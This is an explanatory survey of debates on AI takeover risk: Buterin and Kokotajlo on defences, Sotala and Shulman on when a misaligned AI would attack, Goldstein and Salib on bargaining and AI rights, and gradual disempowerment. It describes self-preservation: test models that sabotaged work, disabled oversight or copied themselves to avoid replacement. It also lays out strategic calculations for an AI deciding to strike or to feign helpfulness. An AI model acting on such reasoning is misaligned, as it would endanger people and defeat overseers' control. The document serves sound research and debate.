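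In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He points out that only the leading AI seems to benefit from the new technology, while everyone else's defences stay about the same, even though most diseases are curable by 2029 in the scenario. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can put air filters and disease sensors in buildings.

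He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and better immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 15 others. Dividing by 18 gives about 0.8, and an outbreak dies out when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average.

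This only works if nearly everyone has the protection. If it covered 90% of contacts, each person with measles would still infect about 2.25 others, so the disease would spread. Buterin thinks a good chance of even partial failure could deter an attack by an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't claim that people would escape unharmed.

He names three conditions for such defences to work. Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare. He is optimistic about defending against hacking in the long run, because developers with equally good AI could find the weaknesses first. He wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and helps protect them from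 manipulation.

### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) concedes that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack if a rival company had an aligned superintelligence, and that slower AI progress would leave more time for defences. He also thinks a real conflict would probably be messier than the AI 2027 scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single strike.

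But he denies that people in the scenario would have the AI that Buterin's defences require. Nobody there has learned how to make AI loyal to anyone, and the leading systems are all misaligned. They would sabotage any protective device that threatened their plans. A friendly AI six months behind would probably also lose. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario, predicting that the difficulties would become obvious once Buterin had to say who would build the defences and when.

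Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, was more hopeful on both points. If building factories and weapons takes years, a six-month lead in AI may not matter much. People could also ask human experts for the best defence ideas and become suspicious if the AI had left some out. Kokotajlo answered that people rarely agree on what an organization ought to be doing, so an AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it.

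Buterin and Kokotajlo therefore disagree more about whether people would have a capable AI they could trust than about air filters. Buterin's reply is strong if several independent developers are close to the frontier and at least one has a trustworthy system, but weak in Kokotajlo's scenario, where he assumes that no trustworthy system exists. Yudkowsky added that defences do not appear just because they are possible, and asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

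### Waiting for people to build what is needed

Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, returned to the question in July 2025 in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Asked whether a takeover would be easy or hard for significantly superhuman AI, he guessed that many of the obstacles would lie in getting AI systems at different companies to coordinate. He thought people would be in great trouble if almost all of those systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

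He also suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to do nothing. If it were helpful, honest and harmless, people would put it in charge of more and more. It would then get its computers, factories and robots without hiding a headquarters or recruiting conspirators.

Karnofsky thinks much depends on the period when AI is only about as capable as people. If takeover is nearly impossible during that period, people can get useful work from AI and prepare for stronger systems. AI's dependence on human labour makes takeover harder at this stage, and would do so for longer if people kept running power supplies and making repairs. But the owners of power stations and factories will save money by automating them.

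## How large an advantage an AI would need before acting against humans

An AI that can wait for people to build everything it needs has little reason to attack until it is almost certain to win. But its developers may replace it first, or another AI may overtake it. An AI facing either risk might act with a much smaller advantage.

An AI could cause a catastrophe without a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination, since it could destroy civilization and itself together. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala therefore uses a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people.

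An AI could gain the advantage it needs without being better than people at everything. Sotala focuses on hacking, biological warfare and manipulating people. How good the AI must be at these depends on the defences it faces. It may not need superhuman intelligence at all, since a person authorized to use a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a world war.

Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800. The COVID-19 pandemic killed more people than that, and humans stayed in control. An AI with a major strategic advantage may therefore be far from able to take over. Sotala answers that a catastrophe could disrupt institutions and make it harder for people to cooperate and plan ahead, so the next uncontrolled AI might do even more damage.

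### Why an AI might not wait

Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each should therefore act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success now and would have an 80% chance in three years. If it faces a 50% risk each year of being replaced or overtaken, it has only a 12.5% chance of lasting three years. Waiting therefore gives it a 10% chance of success, which is worse than acting now. If the yearly risk is 10%, waiting gives it a 58% chance, and it does better to wait.

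An AI might also act early because it isn't trying to take over the whole world. Sotala suggests that it might only try to gain some independence from its developers so that it could defend itself against more powerful AI systems.

In a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned systems that are not yet very capable. Each system expects to fail if it turns on humans, but expects to do worse if it waits for a stronger one to appear. Several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. If ten such systems each had an independent 5% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. The attempts would probably not be independent, because people would tighten security after the first failure. But if the other systems expected this, they would have another reason to act quickly.

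If an AI acts against humans early, they have the advantage that it is still weak. Developers who replace their models often may provoke more attempts, but they would face less capable AIs and get a clearer warning.

AI systems have already resisted replacement in tests. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) describes two studies in which models learned that developers would replace them with systems that had different goals. Some deliberately made subtle mistakes, tried to disable their oversight software, or tried to copy themselves to another server. The researchers set up these situations to see whether such behaviour was possible, so the results do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. The models were far too weak to threaten anyone.

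### The chance of success an AI would require

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how the AI values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. Let *W* be the value to the AI of winning, *L* the value of failing, and *C* the value of continuing to cooperate. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The AI does better by acting when this is greater than *C*, which means when

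*p* > (*C* − *L*) ÷ (*W* − *L*).

The table sets the value of winning at 1.

| The AI's situation | *C* | *L* | Chance of success required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation gives it much of what it wants | 0.6 | 0 | 60% |
| Cooperation gives it almost nothing | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |
| Cooperation gives it much, and failure is very costly | 0.6 | −1 | 80% |
| It expects the same fate whether it cooperates or fails | 0 | 0 | Anything above zero |

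An AI with a 30% chance of success would therefore attack in the second case but not in the first. The advantage it needs depends on its goals and how people treat it, as well as its abilities. Putting an AI in charge of a large company, for example, would give it more resources for an attack, but also more to lose.

The agent at Hugging Face sacrificed its run because it expected the scorer to disqualify it anyway. Its reasoning was much like that in the last case, although it was not trying to gain power over people.

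Shulman suggested two ways to make aggression less attractive if developers cannot make AI reliably safe. They could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, or people could credibly commit to making cooperation almost as valuable to a dangerous system as winning.

The first remedy depends on how much an AI values additional resources. Suppose people give an AI 1% of the world's resources. If its goal is to make as much of something as possible, so that twice the resources are twice as good, *C* is 0.01 and a 1% chance of success is enough. If the value it gets rises only with the square root of its resources, *C* is 0.1 and it needs a 10% chance. If 1% of the world's resources gives it 99% of everything it could want, *C* is 0.99 and it needs a 99% chance.

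### Whether most goals favour a takeover

Grace doubts that many goals would make a takeover worthwhile. She wants a good romance, for instance, and controlling the universe might help a little, but it would be an absurdly inefficient way to get one. She says the same of almost any human goal. AI could probably take over more easily than she could, and might be better at surviving the end of human civilization. But she asks whether a takeover would be so much easier for AI that it would go from laughably unhelpful to obviously the best move. She considers this quantitative question unanswered.

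Adding the losses from the attempt itself to the rule shows how strong her objection is. If an attempt lowers the AI's payoff by *K* whether or not it succeeds, the required chance becomes (*C* + *K* − *L*) ÷ (*W* − *L*). With *C* at 0.9, *K* at 0.2 and *L* at 0, the required chance is 110%, so the AI should not try even if it is certain to win. If *C* is 0.05 instead, a 25% chance is enough.

Grace's example of an AI with a high *C* is one that tries to maximize Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. People might end up buying far too much from Amazon, but killing everyone would never look like the best strategy. An AI that cares only about the near future would have even less reason to take over. Similarly, someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend the time raising money to invest in playing better. If an AI valued each year 20% less than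 the one before, a prize ten years away would be worth only about 11% as much as an immediate one.

The rule also assumes that an AI consistently takes whatever action best serves its goal. Grace thinks useful systems may be far less consistent than this. For example, people are content with a thermostat that controls the heating, although one that did everything possible to keep a room at the right temperature would also buy research and build a mining empire. She expects companies to avoid the most extreme maximizers, because a small mistake in specifying such a system's goal could seriously harm its owner.

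One of Grace's readers replied that people rarely think about taking over the universe because they can't do it. But some political leaders could destroy most of humanity, the reader argued, and an AI might be able to manipulate one of them or hack a nuclear warning system. The reader agreed that taking over the universe would require a very ambitious goal, but thought a much simpler goal might give an AI reason to destroy humanity. Another reader expected competition to favour ambitious goals, because an AI told to accumulate money should earn more than one told to behave like a human investor.

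Rival AI systems weaken Grace's objection further, because even an AI with a modest goal may need to protect itself from them. If a rival is about to take over, the AI can no longer expect to keep what it gets from cooperation, so its *C* falls even though its goal has not changed.

Grace shows that having a goal is not enough to make a takeover attractive to an AI, and her critics show that a few ambitious or threatened systems could be dangerous even if most are content. Nobody has measured the values in the rule for a real AI, and developers could not reliably learn them by asking it, because an AI planning to attack would have reason to lie.

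### Why a deal is usually better than a war

Even if people and AI systems want incompatible things, they may do better by making a deal than by fighting. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies a theory that the political scientist James Fearon used in 1995 to explain wars between states. In the theory, two sides compete for a fixed amount of resources. A war destroys a share *d* of them and gives the winner the rest.

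If the AI's chance of winning a war is *p* and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources, the AI would get *p*(1 − *d*) of the original resources on average, and people would get (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These shares add up to 1 − *d*, so by avoiding war the two sides can always divide the remaining *d* and both be better off. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources. On average, war would leave the AI with 24% of the original resources and people with 56%. Any deal that gives the AI between 24% and 44% is better for both.

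Under present law an AI owns nothing, and a share of zero is well outside that range. If it also gained nothing from its ordinary work, peace would be worth nothing to it, while even a 10% chance of winning would make war worth 8%. The theory therefore predicts peace only if people are willing to offer the AI something.

Disagreement about who would win a conflict can prevent a deal. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while people think they have a 60% chance. If fighting would destroy 20% of the resources and the winner would take the rest, the AI wants at least 56% of the original resources and people want at least 48%, which adds up to 104%.

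Goldstein thinks people and AI are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. No such war has ever happened, and an AI's test scores do not show how likely it would be to win. The two sides might also use very different weapons, since a biological attack would not harm a computer. Either side might bluff, and many people may refuse to believe that it is possible to bargain with an AI.

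### Promises and shifting power

A deal can also fail even if both sides agree about their chances, because neither can trust the other to keep it. This is most likely when one side is quickly becoming stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a shift in power.

Suppose people would have an 80% chance of winning a war with AI this year but only 30% from next year on, and a war would again destroy 20% of the resources. Fighting now would give people 64% of the resources a year on average. From next year, the AI could insist on 56%, leaving people at most 44%. Over three years, people would get an average of 1.92 years' worth of resources by fighting now, but at most 1.88 from peace, even if the AI gave them everything in the first year. The AI could promise to accept less later, but nobody could enforce that promise.

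Goldstein thinks AI makes this problem unusually severe because its abilities may improve suddenly. When power shifts gradually, the two sides can sometimes adjust their deal, but a jump in ability leaves them no time to do so.

Some compromises would themselves shift power, since an AI would become weaker by accepting an off switch and stronger by gaining even a limited right to improve itself. An off switch is also hard to divide, but Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes do not explain wars by themselves. The two sides could draw lots instead of fighting, for instance, but the loser would have to keep its promise to give up the prize.

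If a war did start, both sides might want to limit it. Countries have done this by respecting borders, sparing civilians or avoiding nuclear weapons. An AI may have no territory or civilians, so it would be harder to find limits that applied equally to both sides. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

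Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities more carefully, limiting how fast they improve, and designing AI to analyse information more as people do. More controversially, he suggests giving AI systems territory of their own or a role in democratic government. Limiting the speed of improvement addresses the shift in power most directly, but competing companies and states would all have to respect the limit.

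### Rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law would lead people and AI into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to attacking each other. They illustrate this with invented payoffs, listing the AI's first in each cell.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
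| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

An "attack" by people includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or completely controlling it. Companies already do these things routinely, and Salib and Goldstein expect companies to keep doing them. If an AI's goals overlap with its company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. Threatening the AI with punishment would not deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

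Promising not to delete the AI might not be enough either. Suppose people still make the AI work for them but treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI does better by obeying than by rebelling, which would bring it only 1,000, and people do better than if they left it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the AI the 1,000 it needs would leave people with 2,999. They would then do better by leaving it alone, which would tempt it to attack. People would also be tempted to break the promise, because anything they give the AI leaves less for them.

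Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as corporations can. A company might offer an AI computing time for its own projects in return for a cancer treatment, and both would gain. An agreement not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue, but many small trades could make peace more valuable than war. AI systems would also have property to lose, so courts could deter them with fines. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary for this purpose.

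In their example, each side would gain more by attacking a peaceful opponent than by keeping the peace, unless trade made peace worth more than 2,000 extra to each. Even then, a side that expected an attack would get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. Trade can therefore make peace stable only if each side already trusts the other not to attack.

### What critics answer

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can continue even if AI is better at everything, in reply to the objection that people would soon have nothing to sell. Suppose an AI can do either 100 units of research or 10 repairs in an hour, and a person can do 1 unit of research or 1 repair. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each repair it does, while the person gives up only 1. If the AI trades the person 5 units of research for each repair, both gain.

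This shows that people would still have something to trade, but not that they could live on what they earned. Horses could still pull loads after the tractor arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them because they cost more to feed than they were worth. An AI might likewise choose to use people's land and energy itself, unless people could still enforce laws against it.

Critics also worry that an AI would use its rights to become powerful enough to attack. It could openly buy computers and factories itself, whereas Karnofsky thought an AI might need human allies to rent property. Salib and Goldstein suggest paying AIs in computing time, which an AI could use to improve itself, causing the shift in power that makes deals fail. They reply that the rights would probably make conflict less likely in cases where they made any difference. Open ownership would also let the authorities see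 what an AI had bought, though an AI could still hide some purchases.

The model is very simple, treating all of humanity as one player and all AI systems as another. Peace with humans would not protect an AI from a rival AI, so Sotala's reason for acting early would remain unless the law also protected AI systems from one another. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs could produce a different game. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a response that builds on their work, notes that there is almost no other formal analysis of conflict between people and AI to compare it with.

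Goldstein's paper and the joint article both concern AI that is roughly as powerful as people. Goldstein compares a dramatically stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who has no reason to bargain with the ants. Under the decision rule, an AI that values cooperation at 0.6 will keep the peace while its chance of winning is below 60%, but not once that chance reaches 95%. People would then have to offer it much more, or have already made sure that it did not want to take over.

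## Loss of human control without a takeover

People could lose control of their future even if no AI tries to take over. In several arguments for AI catastrophe, people keep their property and legal powers, but these gradually stop having much effect. Doubts about whether AI could defeat organized humanity don't weaken these arguments, because they don't require AI to defeat anyone.

One of Grace's critics expected developers to keep building stronger AI until some system could overpower humanity. When a reader replied that defences would improve too, the critic said that the slow loss of control Paul Christiano had described was the more robust worry.

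### Goals that AI can measure

Christiano gave his account in 2019, in the first part of *What failure looks like*. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly tell whether the help worked. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects AI to improve faster at persuading Bob than at advising him.

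People will therefore tend to give AI a measurable substitute for what they want, and the two may come apart.

| What people want | What AI pursues | What happens eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Less crime | Fewer complaints and a greater sense of security | Police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints |
| Companies that serve their customers | Profit | Companies manipulate customers and capture regulators |
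| Real control over investments | Wealth on paper | Advisers persuade investors that they are having an effect |
| Laws that solve problems | Laws that seem to solve problems | Voters can no longer see the problems |

For a while, people would notice such failures and choose better measures. But as the systems became more complex, people would need AI to correct them, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. Christiano thinks people might never all agree at any one moment that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a time. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he said that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would oppose it.

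### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a broader argument, which applies even if each AI does exactly what its user asked. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people's work and cooperation, which creates an incentive to look after people even when nobody demands it. They think this dependence may matter more than deliberate control, and that it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

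| System | Why it needs people now | What AI could change | What people could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | They do the work and spend what they earn | AI does the work, so households lose their wages | Spending power and the threat of a strike |
| Culture | Ideas need human followers to survive | AI creates ideas and spreads them, even to other AI | A limit on how harmful an idea can become |
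| State | They pay taxes and staff the offices, police and army | Taxes come from AI profits, and machines enforce orders | The government's reasons to listen, and officials who can refuse |

In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaces most workers, companies will have less reason to produce what ordinary households want. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to replace workers with AI because their competitors will. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it, which speeds up the replacement.

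They distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy. If human income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, for example, people's share would fall to a tenth of what it was. In "absolute disempowerment", AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs.

A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would replace the lost wages, but people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that a healthy state could simply repair the economy, or that a healthy economy could simply repair the state.

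Their main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and need less tax from their citizens. Such states often give citizens less say in government, but political scientists disagree about whether the income is the cause. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy across 113 countries. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a loss of dependence on taxpayers. However, Norway still needs Norwegians as workers, officials and soldiers, and no existing state shows what would happen if people were not needed in any of these roles.

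### How smaller disruptions could combine

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" with "accumulative" risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, enormous event, usually caused by a single superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many less serious disruptions weaken society over years until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

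Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and personalized propaganda have destroyed trust in public information, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that distrust one another cannot organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each earlier problem makes the next failure worse, though none of them alone could have ended civilization.

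A simple calculation shows how gradual weakening could have a sudden effect. Suppose each system that fails brings down *r* others on average. As long as *r* is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) failures in total, which is 2 if *r* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Once *r* passes 1, a failure can spread through the whole network. But the calculation also suggests that people would get a warning, since typical breakdowns would become several times larger well before *r* reached 1. Kasirzadeh wants regulators in different sectors to share data to spot such patterns.

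She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and points out that COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years. Her scenario ends in large wars, but RAND's team thought that some people would probably survive even a full nuclear war.

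### What the arguments drop and what they add

None of these arguments depends on an AI being able to outfight or outwit humanity, or on AI systems secretly cooperating. Christiano's argument does depend on AI pursuing slightly wrong goals, while Kulveit and colleagues try to make their case without that assumption.

The arguments depend instead on people adopting AI widely and letting it make important decisions, not only do routine work. They also depend on competition being so strong that anyone who holds back loses out, and on people failing to correct course during what could be decades of change.

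The more AI adds to growth, the more a country stands to lose to its competitors by being cautious. Suppose a cautious country grows by 3% a year and a less cautious rival of the same size grows by 6%. After 25 years the rival's economy would be about twice as large, a gap many countries already live with. If AI let the rival grow by 23% a year instead, its economy would be over 80 times as large, and the cautious country might be unable to defend itself or buy scarce resources.

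Safety tests on individual models would do little to prevent this kind of failure, because each model might behave well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to people who cannot afford to live. Most of the protection against that outcome has to come after developers release their systems, from how society uses AI and provides for people.

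A slow loss of control could also make a takeover easier. An AI that could never have beaten the organized humanity of 2026 might succeed after people had handed over their armies and offices. The second part of *What failure looks like* concerns AI systems that do seek influence, and in it Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it.

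### Life among stronger institutions

The reader who questioned Grace's critic was not sure that Christiano's world would be worse than today's. People already deal with companies and states that are, in a sense, smarter than they are. Companies sometimes use clever marketing to sell them bad products, yet they live far better than Stone Age people, who controlled their own lives more directly. Others add that control has always been limited. Even in a democracy, a majority that wanted a particular data centre switched off might not get its way.

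Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies and states have treated people well partly because they needed them. The critic answered that a measurable target can help at first and do harm later.

Suppose a company's profit keeps rising with the effort *x* that AI puts into raising it, while the benefit to customers is 10*x* − *x*². The benefit grows until *x* reaches 5, because the easiest way to make money is to sell customers something good. Beyond that point it shrinks, as the company increasingly profits by misleading them. At 10 the benefit is zero, and at 12 customers are worse off than if the company had made no effort. On this view, centuries of benefit from the profit motive don't show that pursuing profit much harder would also be good.

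The American bank Wells Fargo went past this point without AI. It set its staff demanding sales targets, and between 2009 and 2016 they opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may never have agreed to. Journalists and regulators eventually exposed the practice, and the bank paid billions of dollars in penalties. Christiano expects such practices to be harder for outsiders to discover once AI is good at hiding them. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* accepts that AI might widen the gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals, but questions whether the result is likely enough to worry about. Nobody knows where the peak of the curve lies for most targets, or whether AI that checks products and exposes fraud would keep moving it further away.

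### Whether owners and voters could step in

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique from August 2025, disputes the claim that people would lose their economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. For example, if AI did all the work and kept the 60% of income that now goes to labour, people would still get the other 40%, and a 50% tax on AI wages would raise their share to 70%.

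People with money would also keep their influence over culture, because producers would still have to please them. If AI manipulated some people, they would visibly do badly, and others would avoid copying them.

But the critic agrees that ownership would be very unequal. In the United States, the poorer half of households owns only about 1% of company shares. Without wages, people who own so little would depend on tax-funded support from governments that no longer needed their labour. The critic therefore expects a small group of owners, executives and officials to end up with most of the power. That would be a serious loss for everyone else, but control would pass to other people rather than to AI.

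The critic finds it hard to see how that small group would lose control too. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders could negotiate with one another. If developers had learned to make AI honest, these leaders would also learn from its advice that they were heading for disaster. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The computer scientist Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, is far more pessimistic. His personal estimate in 2024 was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction.

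Defenders doubt that owning things is enough to keep humans in control. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs who used new technology better. Shareholders today often know little about what their companies do, and AI would make companies harder to follow. This reply shows how particular owners could lose power, but the aristocrats lost it to other humans. For all humans to lose power, AI systems would have to gain property of their own, or make decisions for their owners that the owners would reject if they understood them.

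The critic also built the strongest case for the other side and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, hundreds of companies sell AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. Good advice is available to everyone, but most customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People who insist on honest AI become a shrinking minority because they use AI less and start fewer companies.

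### Resistance

A slow process would give people time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe almost without opposition, and in which feedback always makes things worse. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people who lose their jobs or independence to organize against those who profit from AI, and thinks the resulting conflict could slow, reverse or split the process. Many of the workers affected will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier generations of displaced workers. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI.

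He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies, so he thinks a single worldwide loss of influence is unlikely.

His historical examples are less encouraging. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their trade. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. British workers did gain better pay and the vote over the following century, but by then factories and armies needed them in huge numbers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. They also think governments could use AI to predict and stop unrest before it became dangerous. If so, protest would work best early, while employers and governments still relied on the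 protesters.

### How bad the loss would be

People could lose influence and still live well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to get it back. Whether a society has reached that point is partly a value judgement, because someone has to decide whose influence matters, and which kinds.

The reader who questioned Grace's critic pointed out that the answer depends on one's ethics. If the total good humanity could achieve over millions of years matters most, a comfortable but powerless humanity loses almost as much as an extinct one. But for someone who cares mainly about people alive now and their children, a life slightly better than in 2022 is far better than death. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome an existential catastrophe largely because of the lost potential, but they also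 think people could go extinct if they could no longer secure food and energy.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might achieve what they want better than they could. A surgery patient, for example, gives up control for an hour and gets what they wanted. But the patient can choose another surgeon next time, while a society that had handed over every decision might be unable to take them back.

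### How much anyone can measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. In June 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* still called for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

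Ordinary economic figures could be falsely reassuring, because wages could hold steady or rise in the early years of a harmful future just as they could in a harmless one. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do every task. This can happen because the tasks left to humans become more valuable, until there are too few of them to employ everyone.

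The best data so far concern individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not fit their own values. In one pattern, users asked the AI for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. The most common severe problem, a risk of badly distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

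Moderate or severe cases became more common in the feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who gave feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more highly than average. This gives some support to the idea that people will choose AI that weakens their judgement, and that companies which train AI on users' ratings will encourage it. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm in single conversations, so they could not see whether users lost influence over their own lives, let alone over society.

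Other research concerns lost skills. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites the case of doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths in the bowel. When they worked without it again, they found growths in 21% fewer examinations. The paper also presents a mathematical model in which skill grows with practice and fades without it. In the model, people keep their skills until AI reaches a certain level of ability, after which their skills collapse, but doing a fifth of all tasks without AI preserves most of their skills. People can lose a skill without losing influence, however. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars but still decides where to go.

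*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a way to define the loss for one person with an AI adviser:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve with the adviser,

where the person's original goals determine the value of both. If someone could have reached 60 alone and can expect 45 with the adviser, the loss is 15. In the model, what the person could secure while ignoring the advice also shrinks as the adviser gains influence. The formula leaves out cases where the adviser changes the person's goals, which is much of what Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues fear. It would also be hard to apply to a whole society, because nobody can observe what people would have achieved without AI.

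Even detailed figures from one company can fail to show whether humans have lost control. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined as AI took over the coding, but managers had chosen to use AI this way and could presumably still have stopped.
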